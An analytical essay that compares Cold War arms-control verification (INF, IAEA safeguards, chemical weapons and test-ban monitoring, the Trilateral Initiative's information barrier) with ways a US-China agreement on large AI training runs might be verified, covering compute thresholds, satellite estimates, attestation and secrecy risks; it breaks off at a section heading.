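According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the Secretary of State declared Russia in material breach on 4 December 2018 and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own obligations in March, and the American withdrawal took effect on 2 August. President Trump had already announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes the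 Russian violation as a key factor in that decision, which allows for other factors.

Baker found no known major failure of detection under the most intrusive US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties, and listed the development of a banned missile among their few serious violations. On that reading, monitoring succeeded, but the two governments failed to resolve the dispute that followed. As in the Krasnoyarsk dispute, the commission had no way to settle a disagreement, but this time the accused government did not give way.

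An outside inspectorate could have kept a right of access after 2001, if the parties had agreed to one, and its finding would have been harder to dismiss as an American accusation. But it is difficult to establish a missile's range by looking at the missile, so the inspectors would probably have needed flight-test data, and therefore help from American intelligence or from Russia itself. Washington would have had to risk revealing how it got its evidence, and Moscow would have had to let inspectors examine a weapon it was determined to keep. A finding against Russia might have changed who got the blame for the treaty's collapse, which matters to allies and voters, but it would probably not have saved the treaty.

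START had meanwhile extended reciprocal inspection to long-range weapons, and its successor, New START, continued the practice. Russia suspended New START, and by August 2026 the treaty had expired, as Dodge notes. No agreement had replaced it, so American and Russian strategic weapons were no longer under treaty limits.

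## Where the superpowers did accept international inspectors

Washington and Moscow kept outsiders away from their own missiles but promoted international inspection almost everywhere else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons, but not in the five countries it allows to keep them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. By June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states.

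### Safeguards for others, offers for themselves

A government under full safeguards declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of the plants and keep watch with cameras and seals. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, made up of 35 governments with no vetoes, decides whether the state has kept its agreement.

Baker notes that the original system concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed secret ones, though every weapon programme it missed was discovered or abandoned before producing a bomb. The superpowers could tolerate such mistakes more easily than mistakes about each other. A secret Iraqi programme was a serious problem for Washington, but it did not threaten the American deterrent the way a large hidden Soviet missile force might have.

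In 1967 Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons complained that inspectors would disrupt their nuclear industries and learn trade secrets, while American firms would escape both problems. President Johnson responded that December by offering to open non-military American nuclear activities to inspectors, and Britain made a similar offer two days later. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, credits the two offers with helping to win over the main industrial countries. The offers were meant to reassure commercial competitors, and they put no limit on American weapons.

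The American agreement entered into force in December 1980. The United States alone decides which plants are eligible for inspection, and the IAEA chooses from that list. The United States can remove a plant from the list if it takes on military work, and can move nuclear material from a listed plant to an unlisted one. The first list had more than 200 entries. Inspecting every eligible American and British plant would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget, so the agency started with two American power reactors and one fuel factory. Some access was substantial. From 1983 to 1985, inspectors could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the machine halls of a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium, a technology that can also make bomb material.

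The Soviet Union followed in 1985 with an agreement covering several power stations and research reactors, which it called "an act of good will". The IAEA published the terms as *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985). Moscow would designate the plants, could remove them later, and could withdraw material simply by notifying the agency. It could also object to individual inspectors. One clause did allow an outside body to judge a superpower. The IAEA's board could find that inspectors were no longer able to verify the material, and Moscow could not take that finding to arbitration. But the clause applied only to material that the Soviet government had chosen to submit and could take back.

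All five recognised nuclear powers now have such agreements. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that material in their selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Allowing such withdrawals would make little sense if the inspections were meant to stop a country from acquiring nuclear weapons.

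### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats its members much more equally. All of them, including the United States and Russia, must declare and destroy their chemical weapons. Those two countries had the largest stocks, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitored the destruction at military sites in both. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants.

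Both governments admitted a third-party inspectorate to places where they kept weapons. They had first tried to do without one by signing a bilateral agreement in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons, cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each and inspect each other, but the agreement never entered into force.

For undeclared sites, the convention provides "challenge inspections". Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 member governments vote against it within 12 hours. The host can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering equipment, switching off computers or letting inspectors enter only a random selection of rooms, but it must then make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way.

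Congress limited the inspections that American negotiators had accepted. The 1998 law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect in the United States bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad and allows the president to deny an inspection that may threaten national security interests. The convention contains no such national security exception, so a president who used this power would violate it. The law also gives other governments a precedent for refusing inspections.

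No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, so no president had to decide. Governments had reasons to hesitate, since a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and help the accused, who could respond with a challenge of its own. In 2018, after an attack in Salisbury with a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm which chemical the attackers had used. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification but did not say where the chemical came from. Britain itself accused Russia but did not request an inspection there.

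Letting inspectors judge violations has been more controversial than letting them inspect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors report facts, and the member governments decide whether a country has broken the treaty. In 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The United States voted for this, and Russia, Syria's ally, voted against. Each government could predict whom the verdicts would hurt, and the superpowers' earlier positions on outside verdicts had not been purely matters of principle either.

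### The test ban: shared data, national conclusions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans the underground explosions that the 1963 treaty did not cover. It has the kind of worldwide monitoring network that negotiators failed to agree on between 1958 and 1963, but needs far fewer foreigners on site. Baker puts the network at about 300 stations, which detect tremors, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. Host countries generally run the stations, which send their data to a centre in Vienna.

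The centre processes the data and distributes it to all members, but leaves each government to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. Governments can add evidence from their own satellites and sensors. This arrangement is close to what Iklé wanted in 1961. The shared data also helps countries without good sensors, though they may still need help interpreting it.

Inspections would be harder to get approved politically than under the chemical convention. At least 30 of the 51 members of the test-ban council would have to approve one, so 22 governments could block it by voting no or abstaining. In the OPCW, an inspection goes ahead unless enough governments vote to stop it, so abstentions help the inspectors. The test-ban rule protects countries from frivolous accusations, but a large power with many friends or trading partners could probably also use it to keep inspectors out.

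American opponents raised different objections in 1999, when the Senate was about to vote. In a Heritage Foundation paper, *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, Spring (1999) argued that very small explosions would escape the sensors. American intelligence agencies could not decide whether Russia had conducted a secret test that September. Spring also feared that people would take a lack of evidence from the elaborate monitoring system as proof that nobody was cheating. And punishment would depend on the UN Security Council, where Russia and China could veto it.

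The objection about small explosions was serious, since the treaty bans tests of any size. But it is a stronger argument against the ban than against international monitoring, because the United States would still have its own sensors and the network could only add to them. The veto matters less than Spring suggested, because the treaty lets a country withdraw if its supreme interests are at risk, so Washington could resume testing without the Council's permission. The objection about false confidence is harder to dismiss, because a government might find it harder to persuade voters that something is wrong if an inspectorate regularly finds nothing.

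The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Baker does not think the treaty is on track to enter into force. Its international monitoring stations operate anyway, and they detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Governments have accepted these stations, but they are not bound to accept inspectors until the treaty enters into force.

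### The Trilateral Initiative

The end of the Cold War left Washington and Moscow with far more plutonium and highly enriched uranium than they needed. In 1993 the United States submitted ten tonnes of the uranium and two of the plutonium to voluntary safeguards, but it could have withdrawn them at will. Much of the remaining surplus was still in bomb components, whose shape, mass and composition were secret. Converting it all to unclassified forms before inspection could have taken decades.

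On 17 September 1996 the American and Russian ministers responsible for nuclear energy met the head of the IAEA in Vienna to discuss international checks on this material. The meeting, recorded in the IAEA's *Trilateral Statement to the Press* (1996), began the Trilateral Initiative, a six-year joint study. The three parties wanted much stricter rules than those of the voluntary offers. Each government would still choose what to submit and when, but it could not then reverse that decision or refuse inspections.

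They considered four levels of verification. Shea, who headed the IAEA office for the project, describes them in *The Trilateral Initiative*.

| Level | What the IAEA would check |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Material that no longer had any secret properties |
| 2 | Secret forms of material, without establishing that they came from warheads |
| 3 | Whether an item was a warhead or a particular warhead component |
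| 4 | Weapons from the point where the warhead came off the missile or bomb carrier |

The parties chose level 2. Level 1 needed no new system, and the higher levels would have put more secrets at risk. Inspectors would therefore be able to confirm that a container held weapons-grade plutonium. They would not be able to confirm that anyone had dismantled a warhead or learn how many warheads the country still had. This project was the closest the two governments came to letting an international body examine their nuclear weapons, but it did not cover weapons in service.

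#### How the information barrier worked

IAEA inspectors normally take samples of nuclear material and measure it as precisely as they can, but they could not do this with bomb components. Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, explains that the three parties examined every measurement method they could think of and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. Showing the data to an international staff might also have broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear powers to help other countries make the bomb.

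Their solution was an information barrier, a closed system that takes the secret measurement, compares it with a public reference value and shows the inspector only whether the item passed. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, lists the three questions it would answer:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is the plutonium weapons-grade, meaning at least ten parts plutonium-239 to one part plutonium-240?
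- Is there more of it than a minimum agreed for that facility?

A green light meant yes and a red light meant no.

The box contained two kinds of instrument. Each plutonium isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a gamma-ray detector can establish that plutonium is present and work out the mix of isotopes. Plutonium-240 also splits spontaneously and releases neutrons in small bursts. By counting how often several neutrons arrive together, a second detector can estimate the mass of plutonium-240. The total mass of plutonium is then

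*M* = *m* / *f*

where *m* is the mass of plutonium-240 and *f* is its share of the plutonium. To take invented numbers, suppose the detectors find 0.18 kilograms of plutonium-240, making up 6 per cent of the total. The container then holds 3 kilograms of plutonium. If the agreed minimum is 2 kilograms, the green light comes on. The inspector learns that there are more than 2 kilograms, and the figure of 3 never leaves the box.

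The minimum has to be fixed in advance, because an inspector who could keep changing it could work out the exact mass, which is secret. Each answer would halve the range of possible masses, and ten answers would narrow a range of 8 kilograms to about 8 grams. The barrier therefore requires strict limits on what inspectors may ask as well as good shielding. A security system would also disable the equipment if anyone opened it.

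#### Could the inspectors trust the green light?

The barrier protected the host country's secrets but made it harder for the IAEA to know whether the result was accurate. The host would build the equipment and certify that it leaked nothing, so it could perhaps also make the machine always show green. If the IAEA supplied the equipment instead, the host would want to examine it by secret methods and might never give it back.

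The experts had partial solutions. The IAEA would have plutonium samples designed to pass or fail each test, so it could check whether the machine ever showed a red light. The host could also build several identical machines and let the agency take one away to examine. Mayhew reports that the parties eventually agreed to design, build and test the equipment jointly. But a machine that worked properly with the test samples might still behave differently with a real component, and in 2001 Shea still called authentication the IAEA's most challenging task.

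The agency could sample containers at random instead of repeatedly testing every one. The experts based the sample size on the assumption that removing about 1 per cent of the monitored stock might be strategically important. If a country had tampered with 1 per cent of the containers in a very large stock, a random check of about 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that had been tampered with. A cheat would also have to defeat the inspectors' seals and surveillance.

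#### What they agreed, and why it stopped

According to Shea, by November 2001 Washington and Moscow were close to agreeing on a model contract with the IAEA and had largely settled how to begin inspections at storage sites at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. Mayhew cites an unofficial estimate of $10 million a year for the whole scheme. Turning the surplus plutonium into forms unsuitable for bombs was expected to cost the United States alone $6.6 billion, so the cost of inspection is a poor explanation for what followed.

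In September 2002 the three parties announced that the working group had fulfilled its task. In their statement, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *HEU Removed from Serbia as Nuclear Terrorism Fears Remain High* (2002), they told experts to begin discussing further co-operation "without delay" and promised another ministerial meeting within a year. Each government was then supposed to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, but according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a seminar report from a research centre in Vienna, those negotiations never took place. American and Russian scientists continued the work without the agency. They demonstrated a prototype in 2009 and were still testing it in 2010.

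Shea later wrote that new administrations in both countries had decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". President Bush's administration did not support the wider disarmament programme that included the project, and President Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. A separate American-Russian agreement of 2000, covering 34 tonnes of plutonium on each side, had also drawn attention away from the project. The two governments told the IAEA about that agreement only when negotiations were nearly finished.

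Washington and Moscow also disagreed on practical matters. Washington wanted to submit whole bomb cores, while Moscow wanted to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first. They had not agreed on when material was beyond military use, or on what would happen if a container failed the test. The working group reported that it had found no technical problem that would prevent inspections, and Rockwood and Shea (2015) maintained in *IAEA Verification of Fissile Material in Support of Nuclear Disarmament* that any nuclear-armed state could work out the remaining details. Both judgements came from people who had spent years on the project, and the authentication problem suggests that they were somewhat optimistic. But if both governments had wanted the scheme, they would probably have kept working on these problems with the IAEA.

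Washington and Moscow had no strong reason to include an international body, even though the information barrier had made secrecy a much weaker reason for excluding one. International inspections would have reassured other countries that surplus plutonium was not going back into weapons. But the two governments would have learned almost nothing from them about the forces they feared, which START already allowed them to inspect for themselves.

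### Three explanations of the pattern

The superpowers may have accepted international inspectors where the weapons mattered less to them, where the burden fell on other countries, or where too many countries were involved for bilateral inspection. The cases support some of these explanations better than others.

| Case | Did it leave the superpowers' main forces alone? | Did the burden fall mainly on others? | Were there too many parties for bilateral checks? |
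| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards in states without nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntary offers | Yes | No, but each superpower limited its own burden | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | No | Yes |
| Comprehensive test ban | No, it restricts weapon development | No | Yes |
| Trilateral Initiative (never used) | Yes | No | No |

The superpowers supported safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty largely because the inspections fell mainly on other countries. That does not explain why they accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the United States and Russia had the most weapons to destroy and inspectors spent years at their military sites.

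The number of parties is a better explanation of why international inspectorates exist. A treaty with 190 members has nearly 18,000 pairs of countries, and most governments could not afford to inspect even a few of the others. An international staff can do the work once for everybody. But the number of parties does not explain why the great powers exempted their military plants from IAEA safeguards, since the agency was already inspecting similar civil plants and could have sent the same inspectors.

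The importance of the weapons best explains the record. This reasoning could be circular, because one could call any weapon unimportant once a government had agreed to let inspectors see it. But there is separate evidence that chemical weapons mattered less. In their 1990 agreement, both governments had already decided that they could do without most of their stocks, and they still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so a mistake by the OPCW would have been unwelcome but not disastrous. The owners of the plutonium in the Trilateral Initiative had likewise declared that they did not need it.

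The test ban fits this pattern less well, because it restricts the development of the weapons the great powers care about most. But its monitoring reveals little about those weapons, since a seismic station records an explosion and not the design of the bomb. The treaty also leaves each government to draw its own conclusions from the data and requires a council vote before inspectors can be sent. Washington and Moscow signed on those terms, but neither is now a party to the treaty.

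## Would AI inspection expose more than nuclear inspection did

A US-China agreement on advanced AI would need monitoring as narrow as the test ban's seismic stations provide, because the computers that train a new model may also hold trade secrets and run military programs. If monitoring cannot be that narrow, the old fear that inspectors will spy applies to AI too, unless satellites can again replace inspectors.

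### An agreement to declare large training runs

Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, has described a deliberately demanding agreement that helps test these questions. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through it on thousands of specialised chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Under Daley's agreement, the two countries would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation. Such a run would be illegal unless its developer had declared it and accepted monitoring.

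Laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large computing clusters would have to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat governed by both countries would receive limited reports on how these organizations used their chips, compare the reports with chip inventories, and ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement would give each country some warning of what the other was building, without capping what either could build. Daley thinks both might want this if neither expected a small lead to become permanent.

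The limit in such an agreement is called a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, explains that negotiators can define it as a total number of calculations or as a processing speed, and must also specify which types of chip to track. The total for one run is roughly

*C* = *n* × *s* × *u* × *t*

where *n* is the number of chips, *s* is the top speed of each chip, *u* is the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and *t* is the length of the run. To take invented numbers, suppose a developer uses 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and achieves 40 per cent of their top speed. Together the chips perform 8 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second, so the run passes a threshold of 10²⁵ after about two weeks.

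An inspector could check a training run's total computation by asking for all four numbers used to calculate it, but those numbers would also be useful to a rival. The number of chips shows how much computing power a country can put into one project, and the share of their top speed that the chips reach shows how good its engineers are. Yet the inspector only needs to know whether an undeclared run passed the threshold.

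### What inspectors could learn

The missile inspectors of 1988 mostly counted and measured things. The table compares what they learned with the secrets inspectors of AI might come across.

| AI secret | Closest thing a missile inspector learned | Would checking for undeclared runs require it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights (the numbers a model has learned) | The size and number of missiles, but not how to build one | No, though the same computers may hold them |
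| Training methods | The dimensions of missile stages | Perhaps in part, if inspectors have to examine the work the chips are doing |
| Customers' data | Almost nothing | No, though the same chips may process it |
| Military uses | Where the other side kept its missiles | Perhaps in part, if military and civilian users share a cluster |
| Security weaknesses | The layout of the bases they visited | Probably in part, because inspectors must know enough about a system to trust its records |

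The biggest difference is that a model's weights can be copied. A Soviet inspector at the American missile plant in Utah could not leave with a missile, but anyone who copies the weights has the whole model. Daley's agreement would not require inspectors to see the weights, so the danger comes from letting foreigners or their equipment near the computers that store them.

Missile inspection exposed more in one respect, because it gave each side a verified list of the other's missile bases. A list of data centres would be useful to a saboteur but much less threatening. But satellites had already found most of the missile bases, and they cannot see the most valuable AI secrets, which are inside computers.

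AI research can also produce secrets unrelated to the training run under inspection. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic 2026). Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards meant to resist quantum computers.

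The statement does not mention formal classification, but the companies and the government are treating the findings much like state secrets. A foreign intelligence service could obviously use the findings until everybody has moved to the new standards. An inspector with wide access to either company could have come across them while looking for something else. Even a narrow inspection might have helped a rival a little. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and a treaty record of when each trained its largest models could help a rival guess those dates.

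Some advocates of an agreement think these worries are exaggerated. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. The article argues that this would expose little that isn't already leaking, because employees move between companies and foreign governments can hack systems or bribe staff.

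That is probably true of many trade secrets, but stolen information is usually incomplete. Inspectors who could search a company's whole archive would let a rival confirm the fragments it had stolen. Khrushchev made the same complaint about Open Skies. The argument is also weaker for secrets that a company can confine to a few people, such as the cryptographic findings. The article cites Cold War missile inspection as a precedent, but those inspectors went to listed sites with escorts and had no right to read the designers' correspondence. In 1987 the United States withdrew its own demand to search anywhere, and it would accept inspection of whole companies only if it feared AI much more than it then feared hidden missiles. The AI Frontiers article predicts such a shock, for example from mass unemployment or new weapons of mass destruction.

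### Where AI sits between missiles and biology

Daley uses two variables from work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. If the two look alike, a treaty needs more monitoring to catch a violation. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to see.

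| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the best prospects for a treaty | Warships: states rely on their own intelligence or on limited inspection |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear fuel plants: close inspection is necessary but tolerable | Biotechnology: close inspection is necessary but reveals too much |

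Biotechnology has both problems. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so inspectors have to look closely, and they may then see commercial processes in the plant that are unrelated to weapons. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing inspectorate. Daley points out that ordinary political disputes, including over export controls, also contributed to this.

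A technology can move between these categories. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and Washington wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this change made missiles easier to limit, independently of any improvement in satellites.

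They expect AI to fall into the same category as biotechnology. The software in a military system may look much like civilian software, and AI is spreading into so many weapons and products that inspecting one system could reveal something about many others. Daley is less pessimistic about the computers used for training. A large cluster is an industrial site that needs power, cooling and thousands of chips from a small number of suppliers, so he places it uneasily between missile silos and biotechnology.

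Daley's agreement would partly avoid the problem of distinguishing uses. Developers would have to declare any large training run whatever its purpose, so nobody would need to decide whether the resulting model was military. Inspectors would still have to distinguish training runs from other work on the same chips, such as answering customers' questions, but that is a narrower technical problem.

An agreement based on a compute threshold would not separate AI's military uses from its civilian ones. One cluster may serve researchers, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. As with missiles that share sites with other forces, any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating may also reveal too much. A compute threshold therefore makes AI less like biotechnology and more like warships, which governments have usually monitored with their own intelligence.

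### What satellites can see

Satellite images can already reveal a good deal about AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimated the capacity of a site in Inner Mongolia. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has built groups of nearly identical three-storey buildings there. Commercial satellite images show that one group has far fewer cooling towers than the others, so it probably does not house powerful AI chips, which produce a lot of heat.

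Four other buildings had dense cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye worked out from the size, type and number of cooling units that the buildings could supply up to 286 megawatts to their computers. Water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades were signs that some of the buildings were in use. Only one building showed no sign of operating.

The images could not show which chips were inside. Cottier and Bye inferred the types from estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming that each chip went into use four months after it was sold. They estimated that the working buildings had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

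An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At 40 per cent of top speed, the whole Horinger site could therefore pass the invented threshold of 10²⁵ calculations in about four days, or two to eight days across the range of the estimate. That makes Horinger worth watching under Daley's agreement. But the building would consume power and give off heat whether its chips were training a new model or serving customers, so the pictures alone could not show whether Huawei had broken the agreement.

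Negotiators could limit the size or power supply of data centres, which satellites can see, much as they limited missile silos in 1972. A power limit would be easier to check from above, but it would restrict all permitted work in the building as well as the training. It would also need frequent revision, since newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity. Missile silos raised neither problem to the same degree, as they had no civilian customers.

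Counting a whole country's data centres is harder than studying one. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report that published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15. They tracked more than 1,000 facilities and put the total at over 24 gigawatts. Governments have spies and better satellites, so they are probably more certain than outside analysts. Even so, they could hardly be as sure that China had trained no new model as American analysts were in 1968 that Moscow had started no new missile complexes.

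Remote monitoring therefore solves only part of the problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to check limits on AI research. It treats finding covert projects and checking how a country uses its declared chips as separate tasks, and it counts damage to privacy as a drawback of each method. Satellites are most useful for finding large sites, but somebody still has to find out what the chips there are doing.

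### Answering one question without opening the model

The most promising way to check whether a cluster's computing work exceeds a threshold is attestation, in which a device produces evidence of how a computer has been used. In a simple version, the chip or a device beside it records how much work the chip does and signs the record with a secret digital key, so a recipient can check which device produced the record and whether anyone has altered it. A program then adds up the records from the whole cluster and compares the total with the threshold. The inspector would receive only the result of that comparison, not the weights, the training data or the exact total.

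A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof could help limit what an inspection exposes. It lets one party prove that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a developer might prove, without opening a sealed set of records, that the total in them was below the threshold. But the proof cannot establish that the records were complete or accurate.

Attestation works on the same principle as the information barrier for plutonium, and it raises the same problem of who builds the device. The United States and China would each hesitate to trust a record from a chip the other had made. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence from the data entering and leaving a cluster, which would not require a processor that both sides trusted. The result would be raw evidence of how the owner had used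 the computers, and others would still have to check it against the rules.

Companies already use some of the underlying technology. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes confidential computing, which lets a customer use an outside AI service while keeping sensitive data from the company that runs it. Microsoft offers such a service, and OpenAI and Anthropic are working on similar ones. OpenAI also has a system that automatically reviews private data for safety problems and releases only signals agreed in advance, which is close to what a treaty would need. But a commercial service protects customers' data from a company that wants to keep their business, while a treaty would have to work even if the government controlling the building and its staff was determined to mislead the other side.

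That more demanding kind of attestation was not ready in 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assessed 20 mechanisms in April and found that most of the highly feasible ones helped with monitoring or administrative enforcement. The ones most useful for a treaty, including meters built into chips and proof of how a developer trained a model, still needed research and development. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a November paper by Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote that methods based on oversight, proof and infrastructure "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing.

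### Baker's optimism and Daley's warnings

In 2023 Baker argued that secrecy need not prevent an AI treaty. Nearly all countries had disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy plants, and the superpowers had told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Countries had also let inspectors near sensitive equipment. Baker thought that if researchers developed private and secure ways to inspect AI chips, the remaining concerns would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control had managed. He recommended starting with a limited system that governments could strengthen later, since the superpowers had inspected intermediate-range missiles before they inspected long-range ones.

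Baker was right about locations, as the Horinger estimate shows. The argument about physical access is less convincing, because an inspector learns much less from standing near a closed missile canister than from having access to a computer that holds a model's weights. The cryptographic findings of 2026 have also made what an inspector might see more valuable. Baker's conclusion depended on preparations that remain unfinished, so events have not disproved it. He also expected governments to accept more burdensome verification if AI risks became more pressing, but the same advances that make AI more dangerous give governments more to hide.

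Daley gives three reasons why technical progress may not be enough. The first, taken from Coe and Vaynman, is that evidence of compliance and military secrets tend to come together. Daley's answer is a requirement he calls filterability, which means that the monitoring system should separate the evidence from the secrets and let the inspected country check what it collected, kept and passed on. A promise from the inspectors to ignore what they see would not meet this requirement. Daley cites experiments that reduced unnecessary disclosure in six limited verification tasks, but considers it a conjecture that the approach would work against a hostile state.

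His second warning is that better monitoring can also mean better spying. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) had already made this point about small satellites and AI. Suppose each cluster reports only the total amount of computing it has done. From several months of reports, a rival might learn how often a laboratory runs large experiments and how reliable its chips are. It could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate when the next model would be ready. It could also store them and analyse them years later with better AI, so the inspected country would have to guess what future systems might extract from them.

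Some of this disclosure is the purpose of Daley's agreement, since each country would accept it to get warning of the other's large runs. The danger is that a rival could learn more than that. Daley fears a vicious circle in which a country worried about spying restricts its reports, and its rival, now less sure that the country is complying, demands more access. Better analysis could speed this up by making each report more revealing.

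The circle is plausible but not inevitable. Better satellites made missile treaties easier, and AI could have a similar effect if it helped governments find large data centres from information they already collect. A rival will analyse public information with or without a treaty, so the fair test is how much more the treaty's own reports would reveal. Daley's warning applies more to detailed reports from inside a cluster than to a single answer about whether a run passed the threshold.

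The third warning is that experts cannot decide how much verification is enough. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the nuclear test ban talks, in which supporters and opponents made technical claims about how well a country could muffle an underground explosion. Muffling was possible, but the two sides chose different assumptions about how practical it was. Opponents treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Panda also thinks political obstacles have limited nuclear verification more than technical ones have, and advises against designing it around worst cases.

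Negotiators would face similar choices over a compute threshold. They would have to decide how large an undeclared training run the system must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Speed matters more than it did for missile bases, because detection comes too late to serve as a warning once a developer has copied the finished model. The threshold would also become outdated as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation. Some models already gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, which involves no new training run to declare.

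Daley suggests that agencies, companies and independent scientists from both countries start testing monitoring systems together before their governments take fixed positions. The nuclear precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. AI is changing too quickly for that timetable, so he proposes short rounds of tests, which could begin unofficially, to find out what each system detects, how much secret information it reveals and how soon it gives warning.

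## Would the United States and China accept an outside judge for AI

Even if monitoring revealed no secrets, someone would have to decide what the results meant. During the Cold War both superpowers kept that decision for themselves, partly because they did not believe anyone was neutral and partly because an outside verdict could limit what they did next. The United States and China discussed AI several times in 2026, and those talks give some idea of whether they would do the same.

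### Two public positions

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. Trump said something similar at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, though accounts of his wording differ. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that he promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". In the first account he objects to international bodies, and in the second to strict rules from any source. Both objections would apply to an inspectorate with real powers.

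China supports international governance of AI centred on the United Nations. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. It would co-ordinate rules and help developing countries use AI, but the proposal did not include inspectors. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, China agreed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times.

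Beijing risks little by taking this position. It has a veto in the Security Council and many friends in the General Assembly, and a body that sets standards does not need to enter Chinese laboratories. The Soviet Union also praised "strict international control" in 1955 while offering inspectors very little access. China may be more sincere, but its sincerity should be judged by what it would let foreigners see, and its AI proposals do not yet address that.

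### The summits of 2026

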